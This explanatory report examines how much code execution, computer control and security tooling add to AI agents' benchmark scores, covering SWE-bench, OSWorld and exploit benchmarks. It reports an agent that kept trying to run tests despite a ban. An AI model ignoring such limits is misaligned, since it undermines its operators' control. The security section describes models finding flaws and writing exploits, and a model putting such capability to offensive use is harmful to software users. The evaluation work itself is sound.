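Banning code execution lowered the two commercial agents' scores by an average of 1.25 points, and none of the differences between the prohibited and unrestricted modes was statistically significant. Of the 400 pairs of attempts by these agents, 21 succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it. If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from execution runs from about −1.7 to 4.2 points. The data are thus compatible with either no effect or a modest benefit that would matter to someone who wants every possible repair. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the two modes were equivalent to within 5 points, and only Codex on SWE-bench Verified met that standard.

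Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and roughly half of those attempts returned a usable result. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated its run on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold that blocked the test commands. Claude Code then solved 63 of the 100 tasks, compared with 67 in the unrestricted mode. This four-point loss is probably the better estimate for that agent, though a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

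The savings differed greatly between agents. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and it finished in about half the time. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and 0.9% fewer on Verified. Even with execution allowed, it ran fewer tests than Claude Code and spent most of its tokens on other things. A company that forbids execution also avoids setting up a working test environment for every repository.

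OpenCode did best with a budget of one point. With unlimited runs, test output filled its 65,000-token input, and it often finished without producing a patch. A weak model can gain nothing from a tool that returns too much text.

### Why running code changed so little

Claude Code and Codex usually found the right file by reading code rather than running it. Even on tasks it failed both with and without execution, Claude Code edited at least one of the correct files 85.7% of the time when it could run code and 84.5% when it could not. Only about half of the code runs it made before its first edit gave any useful clue to the fault's location. The rest ended in set-up errors or uninformative output, such as a message that all tests had passed.

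Running code might also reveal that a patch is wrong, but here the problem was the agents' choice of tests. When agents had tested their patches on tasks they went on to fail, Claude Code's own tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases, and Codex's in all of them. In the bookshop example, an agent might fix the total for two codes worth £5 each, run a test with those two codes and see it pass. The patch can still fail if the hidden tests use a percentage discount, which the agent didn't think to test.

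Larger repairs didn't clearly benefit more from execution. On the 13 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose official fix changed four or more separate places, Claude Code solved six (46.2%) without execution and three (23.1%) with it. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence that execution does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that execution becomes essential as repairs get larger.

The models may also have seen some of the fixes during training, which would reduce their need to test anything. Lin and colleagues argue against this, partly because the training data of OpenCode's model ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified. But that is weak evidence, because Verified is a selection from a benchmark published in 2023, and the fixes were on GitHub even earlier. Their better evidence is that Codex produced the same patch in both modes on only 1% of tasks, which makes word-for-word recall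 unlikely, though Claude Code did so on 24%. A model could still remember roughly where a fault was and what kind of change repaired it.

The sample is also limited. The researchers took the first 100 tasks from each list instead of drawing them at random, so some projects may be overrepresented, and all the tasks are SWE-bench-style Python issues. Lin and colleagues suggest that execution may matter more for speeding up programs or finding security flaws, where the agent needs to observe how the program behaves.

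### Asking for more tests or fewer

Agents also write their own tests, and their prompts often advise it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in only 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These are different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of tests. The researchers therefore changed the prompt for four models, asking two to write new tests and two not to.

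| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in points (95% interval) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) | −32.9% |

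No score moved by more than 2.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The instruction did change the models' behavior. GPT-5.2, for example, switched from writing no tests to writing some on 93.2% of the tasks. It then solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved, which also shows how much results on a single task can vary between runs.

Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks, so a small loss is possible, and Chen, Peng and colleagues say their results don't establish equal effectiveness. The agents in this experiment could still run the project's existing tests and try short commands. They only stopped writing new test files, which had mostly served to inspect the program. In the files that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for tasks it solved, about 20 lines per task printed a value and only about 5 checked one.

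### Exploring or running?

A further test by Jimenez and colleagues helps separate the benefit of finding the right code from that of working on it. They gave models only the lines that the official fix had changed, with 15 lines of context on either side. Claude 3 Opus then solved 9.39% of the full benchmark in a single reply, nearly as much as the 10.46% it solved with SWE-agent. GPT-4 solved only 3.40%, far below the 12.47% that GPT-4 Turbo solved with SWE-agent. More than half of GPT-4's patches still couldn't be applied to the files, a problem that an agent largely avoids by editing the files directly and seeing the result.

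Most of the gain from access to a repository therefore seems to come from finding the right code and editing it reliably. The clearest evidence is that Agentless outscored SWE-agent with the same model even when Agentless ran no code. Running code added 6.3 points to Agentless's score when it had 40 patches to choose from, and probably added no more than about 4 points to the scores of the commercial agents that Lin and colleagues tested.

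This division is better established for the models of 2024 and 2025 than for those of late 2026. The restricted agents show that a strong model does not need to run code for most of these tasks, but they all had full access to the files. To measure how much that access adds today, someone would have to give a current model only the selected files, once, and compare its score with that of the same model exploring the repository without running code.

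## What has control of screen, keyboard and mouse added?

When agents repaired software, everything they needed was in files they could open with shell commands. A lot of office software doesn't offer that access. The bookshop's till program, for example, might show the day's sales in a window but have no command to output them. With computer control, a model can click through such a program as an employee would.

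### From a screenshot to a score

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks that test computer control on an Ubuntu Linux desktop. One task is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The scaffold starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can reset after each run, and opens a presentation in the slide editor LibreOffice Impress. The model receives the instruction and a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels. It replies with a line of Python that moves the mouse or presses keys, such as `click(140, 620)` to select the second-to-last slide in the list on the left. The virtual machine runs the line, and the scaffold sends a new screenshot. The model might then hold Shift, click the last slide and choose "Duplicate" from a menu. The run ends when the model returns DONE or FAIL, or when it reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original tests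 and is now usually 100.

A scoring script then compares the final presentation with the expected one. It doesn't check how the model made the changes, so editing the file directly with a Python script earns the same score as making the correct clicks. According to a review of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a person could complete most of the tasks with fewer than ten clicks, key presses or text entries.

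A text-only system scores zero on the slide task however much it knows about presentations, because it can explain the steps but can't change the file. The only tasks such a system could pass are the 30 impossible ones, which ask for something the software can't do and have FAIL as the right answer. A scaffold that always returned FAIL would score 8.1% without looking at the screen.

OSWorld is unsuitable for calculating a tool gain because the baseline without computer control is zero. Subtracting it leaves the full score, which includes everything the model knows about the software. In mathematics, models could already solve many problems without Python, so the gain showed what Python added to an existing ability. A comparable baseline for OSWorld would need a person to carry out a text-only system's instructions and describe what appeared on the screen. A rise in scores from one year to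 the next isn't a tool gain either, because the models had computer control in both years. The later models may have learned more about the programs, become better at hitting the right button or been allowed more steps.

### How scores passed the human figure

The best system in the original tests scored 12.24%, while computer science students scored 72.36%, taking a median of 112 seconds per task. The students had not used the software before, so experienced users would probably have done better.

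GPT-4 scored 12.24% without screenshots, using the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen, with their names and positions. The best score from screenshots alone was 5.80%, so a trend in screen-only control should start from that figure.

By 2025, many of OSWorld's tasks no longer worked properly. Websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, and some scoring scripts rejected valid solutions. For example, one task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and the script accepted only one of two ways to treat the empty line between them. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, had about ten people spend two months on repairs. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), published on 28 July 2025, announced fixes for more than 300 reported problems. The repairs removed some false failures,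 so part of any rise in scores between the two versions may come from the changed tasks rather than from better models.

Yutori, a company that develops computer-use agents, reproduces the official results for the repaired version in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The table combines some of these results with the two launch results.

| Date | System | Score | Help beyond screenshots |
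|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision | 5.8% | None |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | Accessibility tree, no screenshots |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | None |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Code |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Code, choice among ten runs |
| 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | Code |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | None |
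| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Code |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | None |

A system first passed the human figure in December 2025, but it could run code and choose the best of ten runs. With one run per task and Opus 4.5 alone, the same scaffold scored 66.0%. A system passed the human figure with single runs in February 2026, and the first screen-only systems did so in April. These dates are approximate because the human figure comes from students who did the tasks before they were repaired, and who might have scored higher on the repaired version.

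Scores near 90% may also be close to the highest the benchmark allows. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, such as a wrong reference answer. But some errors make a task too easy. When a user asks to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", the checking script accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. Epoch AI also found that about 10% of the tasks depended on live websites and the maintainers had changed about 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 repairs. A difference of a few points between results from different months is therefore weak evidence of progress.

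### Longer tasks and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced these short tasks with 108 longer ones that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the rules in a PDF, match receipts to bank records and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task midway, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

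Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. Full completion is the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average credit per task. In the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. Full completion fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

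The partial scores have since risen considerably. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), updated on 3 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, also gives full completion for Fable 5.1 and for Sai, an agent from the company Simular. From the two scores, we can calculate how much credit a system earned on the tasks it did not finish:

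credit on unfinished tasks = (partial score − full completion) / (1 − full completion).

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |

Fable 5.1 and Sai are only five points apart in partial score, but Fable 5.1 finished almost 50% more tasks. Full completion is the more useful figure for someone who wants an expense claim paid, because a claim with one wrong amount may be returned. The partial score is better for detecting progress on tasks that no system can finish yet.

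Changes in the test set-up make the newest scores hard to compare. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, while OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra only on tasks that work offline, with simulated delays. The rise in full completion from 20.6% to 41.7% therefore can't be credited entirely to a better model.

### Describing the screen in text

Xie and colleagues tested several models with different descriptions of the same screen, which isolates the effect of one part of the interface. In one condition, called Set-of-Mark, the scaffold draws a numbered box around each element so the model can give a number instead of estimating a pixel position.

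| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 5.80% | 3.48% | 1.06% |

The accessibility tree more than doubled the scores of the two OpenAI models but did not help the Gemini models. The tree gives exact positions, which help a model that understands the task but misses the button. It also adds thousands of tokens of other text, and Xie and colleagues suspect that on crowded screens, such as a spreadsheet with hundreds of cells, the boxes marking those positions add more noise than useful information.

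Leading models can now score well without an accessibility tree. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without one, seven times the best score when the benchmark launched. It is unclear how much the tree would add to a 2026 model's score, because the leaderboard lists no result for Fable 5 with one.

### Clicking against running code

The best system with code actions led the best screen-only system by 4.8 points in August 2025 and by 4.2 points a year later. But these systems use different models, so the leads don't measure how much code actions add. The leaderboard does contain a few results for the same model with and without code actions, at equal step limits.

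| Model | Without code actions | With code actions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56.0% (Agent S2.5) | 53.1% (GTA1) | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 53.6% (UiPath) | 65.8% (OS-Symphony) | 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.1% (UiPath) | 66.0% (Agent S3) to 76.3% (VLAA-GUI) | −1.1 to 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% (model alone) | 81.5% (Pointer) | 9.4 |

Code seems to help in most of these pairs, but the scaffold, named in brackets, also changes and can matter more than code. For example, o3 scored 23.0% alone and 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, without code actions in either case.

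The screen-only systems can also run more code than the labels suggest, because an agent with a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this in a scaffold without a code tool. Asked to collect contact details from several documents into a spreadsheet, the model installed two Python packages for handling tables.

Epoch AI reviewed every OSWorld task and found that about 15%, such as force-quitting a frozen program, need only a terminal. In another 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. For example, in one task the model must fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it. The model has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a short script can do the rest. A higher OSWorld score can therefore come from better scripting rather than better control of the mouse.

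In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured the benefit of adding a command line to screen control. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on recorded runs that combined the two, then tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks. Its success rate was 16.8 points higher with both interfaces than with the screen alone, and it used 57% fewer steps and 44% fewer tokens. The sample left out tasks about the operating system itself, where commands should be especially useful, and tasks that involve several programs. Because the team trained the model specifically to combine the two interfaces, another model might gain less from the same access.

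### Several actions per screenshot

A model can also save time by requesting several actions at once. To fill in a form, it can click a field, type an amount, press Tab and type a date before it receives another screenshot. But if a warning appears after the first click, the remaining actions may go to the wrong window.

Yuan and colleagues tested two Claude models on OSWorld 2.0 with one action per turn and with batches of actions.

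| Model | Actions | Full completion | Partial score | Turns per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $35.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.60 |

Batching cut the number of turns by about half but reduced the cost by only 5% or 6%. With batching, Opus 4.8 made 482 tool calls per task instead of 191. Opus 4.8 fully completed about two more tasks and Opus 4.7 four or five more, but these gains could be due to chance. Opus 4.7's partial score did not improve.

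Part of the benefit may also come from the 500-turn limit, since a batch counts as one turn. The paper's behaviour analysis found that a shortage of steps or time substantially limited Opus 4.7 in 26 of 108 tasks. The results at lower limits fit this explanation. With 150 turns, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of only 20.3% with single actions, while GPT-5.5, which always batches, had 46.7%. With 500 turns, both scored about 49%.

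### Screen and commands on the same tasks

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared clicking with commands on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. One group of agents could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, while the other could change the result only through ready-made commands for each program. Each task had the same goal, starting point and scoring for both groups. Three models took part in both.

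| Model | Screen | Commands | Time with screen | Time with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |

The screen's lead of 24 to 35 points was over agents with a restricted shell. They could use it to inspect files but were not allowed to edit the files directly or write a program that did. The ready-made commands they had could satisfy only 37.6% of the scoring checks, so many tasks were impossible. When the researchers added the missing commands, using the scoring checks as a guide, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper bound, because an ordinary developer would not know the checks in advance. GPT-5.5 was not tested with screen control, so its 69.3% can't be compared with a screen score for the same model.

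Results also vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of software. In the Chrome browser, GPT-5.4 completed 88.2% of the tasks through the screen and none through commands. In engineering and 3D software, it completed 46.9% through the screen and 61.2% through commands. In visual design, it scored 47.1% with both methods. Whether a task looks visual is therefore a poor guide to which method will work better. For example, a command can place the shapes, labels and connectors of a diagram at exact positions, which a mouse might miss.

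*OpenComputer* (2026) comes closer to testing a real shell. It let Claude Sonnet 4.6 use shell commands, Python scripts and ready-made commands on 343 tasks in 14 programs. Agents working through the screen still had higher pass rates, though the agent with the shell was much faster. The researchers had removed programs that can't be used meaningfully from a terminal, so the screen's advantage would probably have been larger on the full set.

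The choice of tasks can reverse the result. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) used 45 smartphone tasks chosen to favour the command line, such as filtering many records by several conditions. All three agents with only a shell did better than all three that used the screen, and they needed about half as many steps. No screen agent solved more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps. A screen agent has to remember what it saw in one app while working in the next, whereas a command can pass the data between them.

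### What a shell still lacks

None of these experiments gives a model a full shell and then adds computer control while holding everything else fixed, but Epoch AI's review allows a rough estimate. If a shell is enough for 15% to 45% of OSWorld tasks, and leading systems with computer control score 86% to 90%, then computer control adds about 40 to 75 percentage points. The true figure could be lower, because a capable agent may be able to script programs in ways the reviewers did not consider. The estimate also comes from a benchmark that consists mostly of tasks in desktop programs. Yuan and colleagues report that only 34% of the published tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, a broader benchmark of professional work, list graphical software as the main tool.

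Agents that control a computer already do much of their work without clicking. Yuan and colleagues found that terminal commands made up 24.7% of the official agents' actions on OSWorld 2.0, and clicks 27.4%. They classified 78% of GPT-5.5's work as mainly code, file operations or direct requests to programs, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which adds a separate shell for OSWorld 2.0, nevertheless describes most of the official baselines as relying only on screen actions.

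Computer control is slower than commands and introduces its own mistakes. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 took 79% longer per task using the screen than using commands. In 61% of the 80 failed screen runs they examined, the model carried out the steps wrongly, for example by skipping a confirmation. In the other 39%, it could not find or operate the right control. Timing also causes errors. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an advertisement drifts across a hotel booking page. The model locates the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. People can close such an advertisement easily, and knowing more about hotel bookings would not help the model do so.

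A model using commands can fail where the screen would have guided it. In another task, GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet. It edited the file's underlying data directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it also failed because it missed one of the approvals.

For a model that already has a shell, computer control is most useful for the parts of a job that commands can't reach or check. Agents trained to use both divide the work roughly this way. The agent in *HybridCUA* (2026) mostly used commands for operating-system tasks (84%) and the screen for Chrome (74%). In a run described in *WeaveBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had several desktop settings to change. It changed one in the settings window, used a command to confirm that it had worked, and then set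 the rest with a few commands because that was faster.

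## How much do tools add to finding software vulnerabilities?

In the repair experiments, agents often ran tests that passed even though their patches were wrong. An agent looking for vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, can get a more reliable signal. Suppose a model reads the bookshop's ordering software and suspects that a very long delivery address would overwrite other data in memory. A text-only system can explain this suspicion, but somebody else has to test it. A model with a shell can enter a long address in a test copy of the program and, if it crashes, confirm that the flaw is real.

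Software can detect such crashes automatically. AddressSanitizer, a checking tool that developers build into a program, stops the program and prints a report when it misuses memory. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 112 bugs Anthropic sent to the makers of Firefox while testing Claude Opus 4.6 were real. Automatic checking also makes repeated attempts more useful, because a program can pick out the successful one.

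A run without a crash proves much less, because the model may have tried the wrong input. Some flaws never cause a crash, such as one that lets a customer read other people's orders. Others, called race conditions, depend on the exact timing of two processes. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), a paper on a model trained to detect vulnerabilities, notes that race conditions typically can't be determined without running the program, but any single run may miss the timing that triggers them.

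### What Project Naptime changed

The best-known jump in scores came from Project Naptime, a scaffold that Glazunov and Brand (2024) developed at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. They reported that the top scores on two parts of a Meta benchmark rose from 0.05 to 1.00 for "buffer overflow" and from 0.24 to 0.76 for "advanced memory corruption". They summarised this as an improvement of up to 20 times.

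*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the benchmark earlier that year. Bhatt and colleagues generated many of the test programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. In a buffer-overflow test, the model must supply an input that overruns the memory reserved for it and changes a neighbouring value. It earns half a point for changing the value and a full point for bringing it into the required range. In a memory-corruption test, it earns a point for triggering the flaw and nothing otherwise. No model did well, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to greatly change how people attack or defend software.

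Their baseline allowed the model very little. It received the whole source file and had to reply with the input alone, in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand changed six things at once:

- A code browser let the model look up functions and the places that use them.
- A Python interpreter let it calculate values and generate precise inputs.
- A debugger let it run the program, pause it and inspect its memory.
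- The model could reason at length, over as many as 16 steps.
- The scaffold automatically checked whether an input had worked.
- The model could make up to 20 independent attempts, and one success was enough.

They also repeated the original test with more attempts, and for memory corruption they added AddressSanitizer to the original set-up. These extra conditions show where some of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from:

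| Set-up | Attempts | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Original prompt | 20 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Original prompt, AddressSanitizer | 1 | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, AddressSanitizer | 20 | – | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 1 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
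| Naptime | 20 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The "20 times" figure comes from comparing one attempt under the old conditions (0.05 in Meta's paper) with ten or more under the new ones. With one attempt each, the score rose 35-fold, from 0.02 to 0.71, and with 20 attempts each, it rose fivefold. The ratio varies so much because the starting score is close to zero. In percentage points, the gains are 69 with one attempt and 80 with 20, so Naptime made a very large difference on this test in both cases. Every success with the original prompt was partial and earned half a point.

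The memory-corruption result is much less impressive. Many of these tests had an unintended easy solution, and GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed it. On the corrected tests, AddressSanitizer raised the score by 14 points because it made crashes easier to detect, but it gave the model no new ability. Allowing 20 attempts added 6 points. Switching to Naptime added 23, but only 6 with a single attempt. The starting figure of 0.24 presumably belongs to another model, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper.

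Even the 23 and 80 points combine the effect of the tools with the effect of letting the model reason, which could be large, as it was in mathematics. Glazunov and Brand did not include a fair baseline, in which GPT-4 Turbo could reason at any length without tools.

The prompt also had a large effect. The original did not say that the program contained a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit one, its score on the buffer-overflow tests rose from 0.26 to 0.72, with the same tools and 20 attempts.

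### Removing one component at a time

Ablations can show which parts of a scaffold matter. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers and phones. The agent received the developers' fix for a flaw and had to write a program that crashed the unfixed kernel in a virtual machine. The researchers removed one kind of help at a time. GPT-5.1 Codex Max ran at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 Codex at medium.

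| What the researchers removed | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, of 100 | GPT-5.1 Codex, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 47 |
| Debugger | 55 | 47 |
| Advice on method in the prompt | 50 | 46 |
| Command-line utilities for parts of the kernel | 46 | 50 |
| Commit messages | 39 | 36 |

Removing commit messages, the notes in which developers explain a change, lowered the stronger model's score by 17 points. The model reproduced 23 flaws only with the messages and 6 only without them. If the messages made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand experiments. None of the other drops was statistically significant. When Pu and colleagues repeated the full test with the stronger model, it reproduced 52 flaws instead of 56, so even the 10-point drop without the utilities may be partly due to chance.

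The debugger contributed little because it mostly confirmed what the agent already had right. The stronger model set breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen line, for 62 flaws. The kernel reached at least one breakpoint in 59 of these cases, including all 29 that ended in failure. In those failures, the agent had usually reached the right code but misunderstood the flaw. Of 13 persistent failures the researchers examined by hand, eight came from a wrong or incomplete analysis of the cause. Without the utilities, agents read more source code and called the kernel's functions directly.

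All these agents could still run their programs on the kernel, so the study does not measure how much execution helps. The stronger model tried an average of 7.4 programs per flaw, and only 6 of its 56 successes came on the first try. The results suggest that an agent that can run code does not need some of the more specialised tools.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to removing execution. Its system combines language models with fuzzing, a technique that runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. One agent marks suspicious places in the code, a second checks them by reading further, and a third writes inputs meant to trigger each suspected flaw. A targeted fuzzer runs these inputs and alters the ones that fail, while a background fuzzer explores the program more broadly.

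The test set contained 40 flaws in 12 open-source projects. They came from the 2025 final of AIxCC, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

| What the researchers removed | Flaws found, of 40 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | – |
| Background fuzzer | 35 | 1 |
| Agent that checks suspicions | 30 | 6 |
| Division of the code into features | 29 | 7 |
| Tools for observing the running program | 28 | 8 |
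| Targeted fuzzer | 19 | 17 |

With only 40 flaws, a drop of six could easily be due to chance, but a drop of 17 is very unlikely to be. The loss was greatest on difficult flaws. The full system found 9 of the 12 flaws that the researchers rated hardest, while the version without the observation tools found only one and the version without the targeted fuzzer found none.

Removing the targeted fuzzer stops the system from both running the model's own inputs and automatically varying them, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes. The drops also aren't shares of the system's success. They add up to 39, more than the 36 flaws it found, because finding a flaw often requires several components. The background fuzzer found 21 of the 36 flaws in the full run, but removing it lowered the total by only one because other parts of the system could find nearly all the same flaws.

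*QLCoder* (2025), a system that writes database-style queries to detect known flaws in source code, shows a similar overlap among its tools. On 20 flaws, removing any one of three lookup tools lowered its success rate by 25 to 30 points (five or six flaws), but removing all its tools lowered it by only 40 points.

The kernel and FuzzingBrain studies gave their agents different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on the value of observing a running program. The kernel agents started with a fix that pointed to the faulty code, and they usually reached it. FuzzingBrain's agents often had to search a whole project for a flaw, then construct an input that got through many layers of functions. In one hard case, they made progress only after a tool showed that their inputs never reached the faulty function.

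Automatic checking can also help by reducing false alarms, even when it lowers the number of flaws found. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes a scanner for servers that offer tools to AI agents. In a test on 100 servers, it reported 150 flaws, of which the researchers confirmed 124. Without the filters that check reports against the source code and known patterns, it reported 519 flaws, of which 168 were real, leaving 351 unconfirmed reports to review instead of 26.

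### A stronger model with much the same tools

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong security skills. Carlini and colleagues tested it with the simple scaffold they had used before. The model is given an isolated environment containing a program and its source code, and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, runs the program to check suspected vulnerabilities, and adds debugging code if necessary.

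Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to do something the attacker should not be able to do, such as run their own code. The following results compare Mythos Preview with other models in the same or nearly the same scaffold:

| Test | Comparison model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits, in several hundred attempts | 2 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 181 |
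| Crashes at the two mildest levels, about 7,000 starting points | 250 to 275 (Opus 4.6) | 595 |
| Full control of a program, same starting points | 0 (Opus 4.6) | 10 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 0 (each of eight public models) | 18 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | 15 (Opus 4.6) | 157 |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's own tests, and the Firefox exploits did not have to get past all of the browser's defences. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) most clearly separates the model's effect from the scaffold's. It tested models on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Every model had the same six tools, including a shell, and up to 300 turns in each of three runs. Only Mythos Preview reached the top level, the ability to run arbitrary code.

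Lee and Brumley then tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. It reached the top level on one flaw instead of none, and an intermediate level on 20 instead of 13. The average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10. Extra messages urging the model to continue or submit its work raised GPT-5.5's count at the intermediate level from 13 to 22 but halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8. The scaffold therefore mattered a good deal for partial progress, but at the top level the choice of model made a much larger difference. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard on which only one other model reached the top level. It did so on two flaws, again with a proprietary scaffold.

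*ExploitGym* (2026) gave each model its developer's recommended scaffold and up to two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both ran in Claude Code, though Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, exploited 120 flaws. When the limit was six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks well past the second hour. A longer run helps only if the model can use the extra time, which also matters for interpreting the UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets.

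### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

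The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, after Mythos Preview became available. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the organisations could search far more code than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

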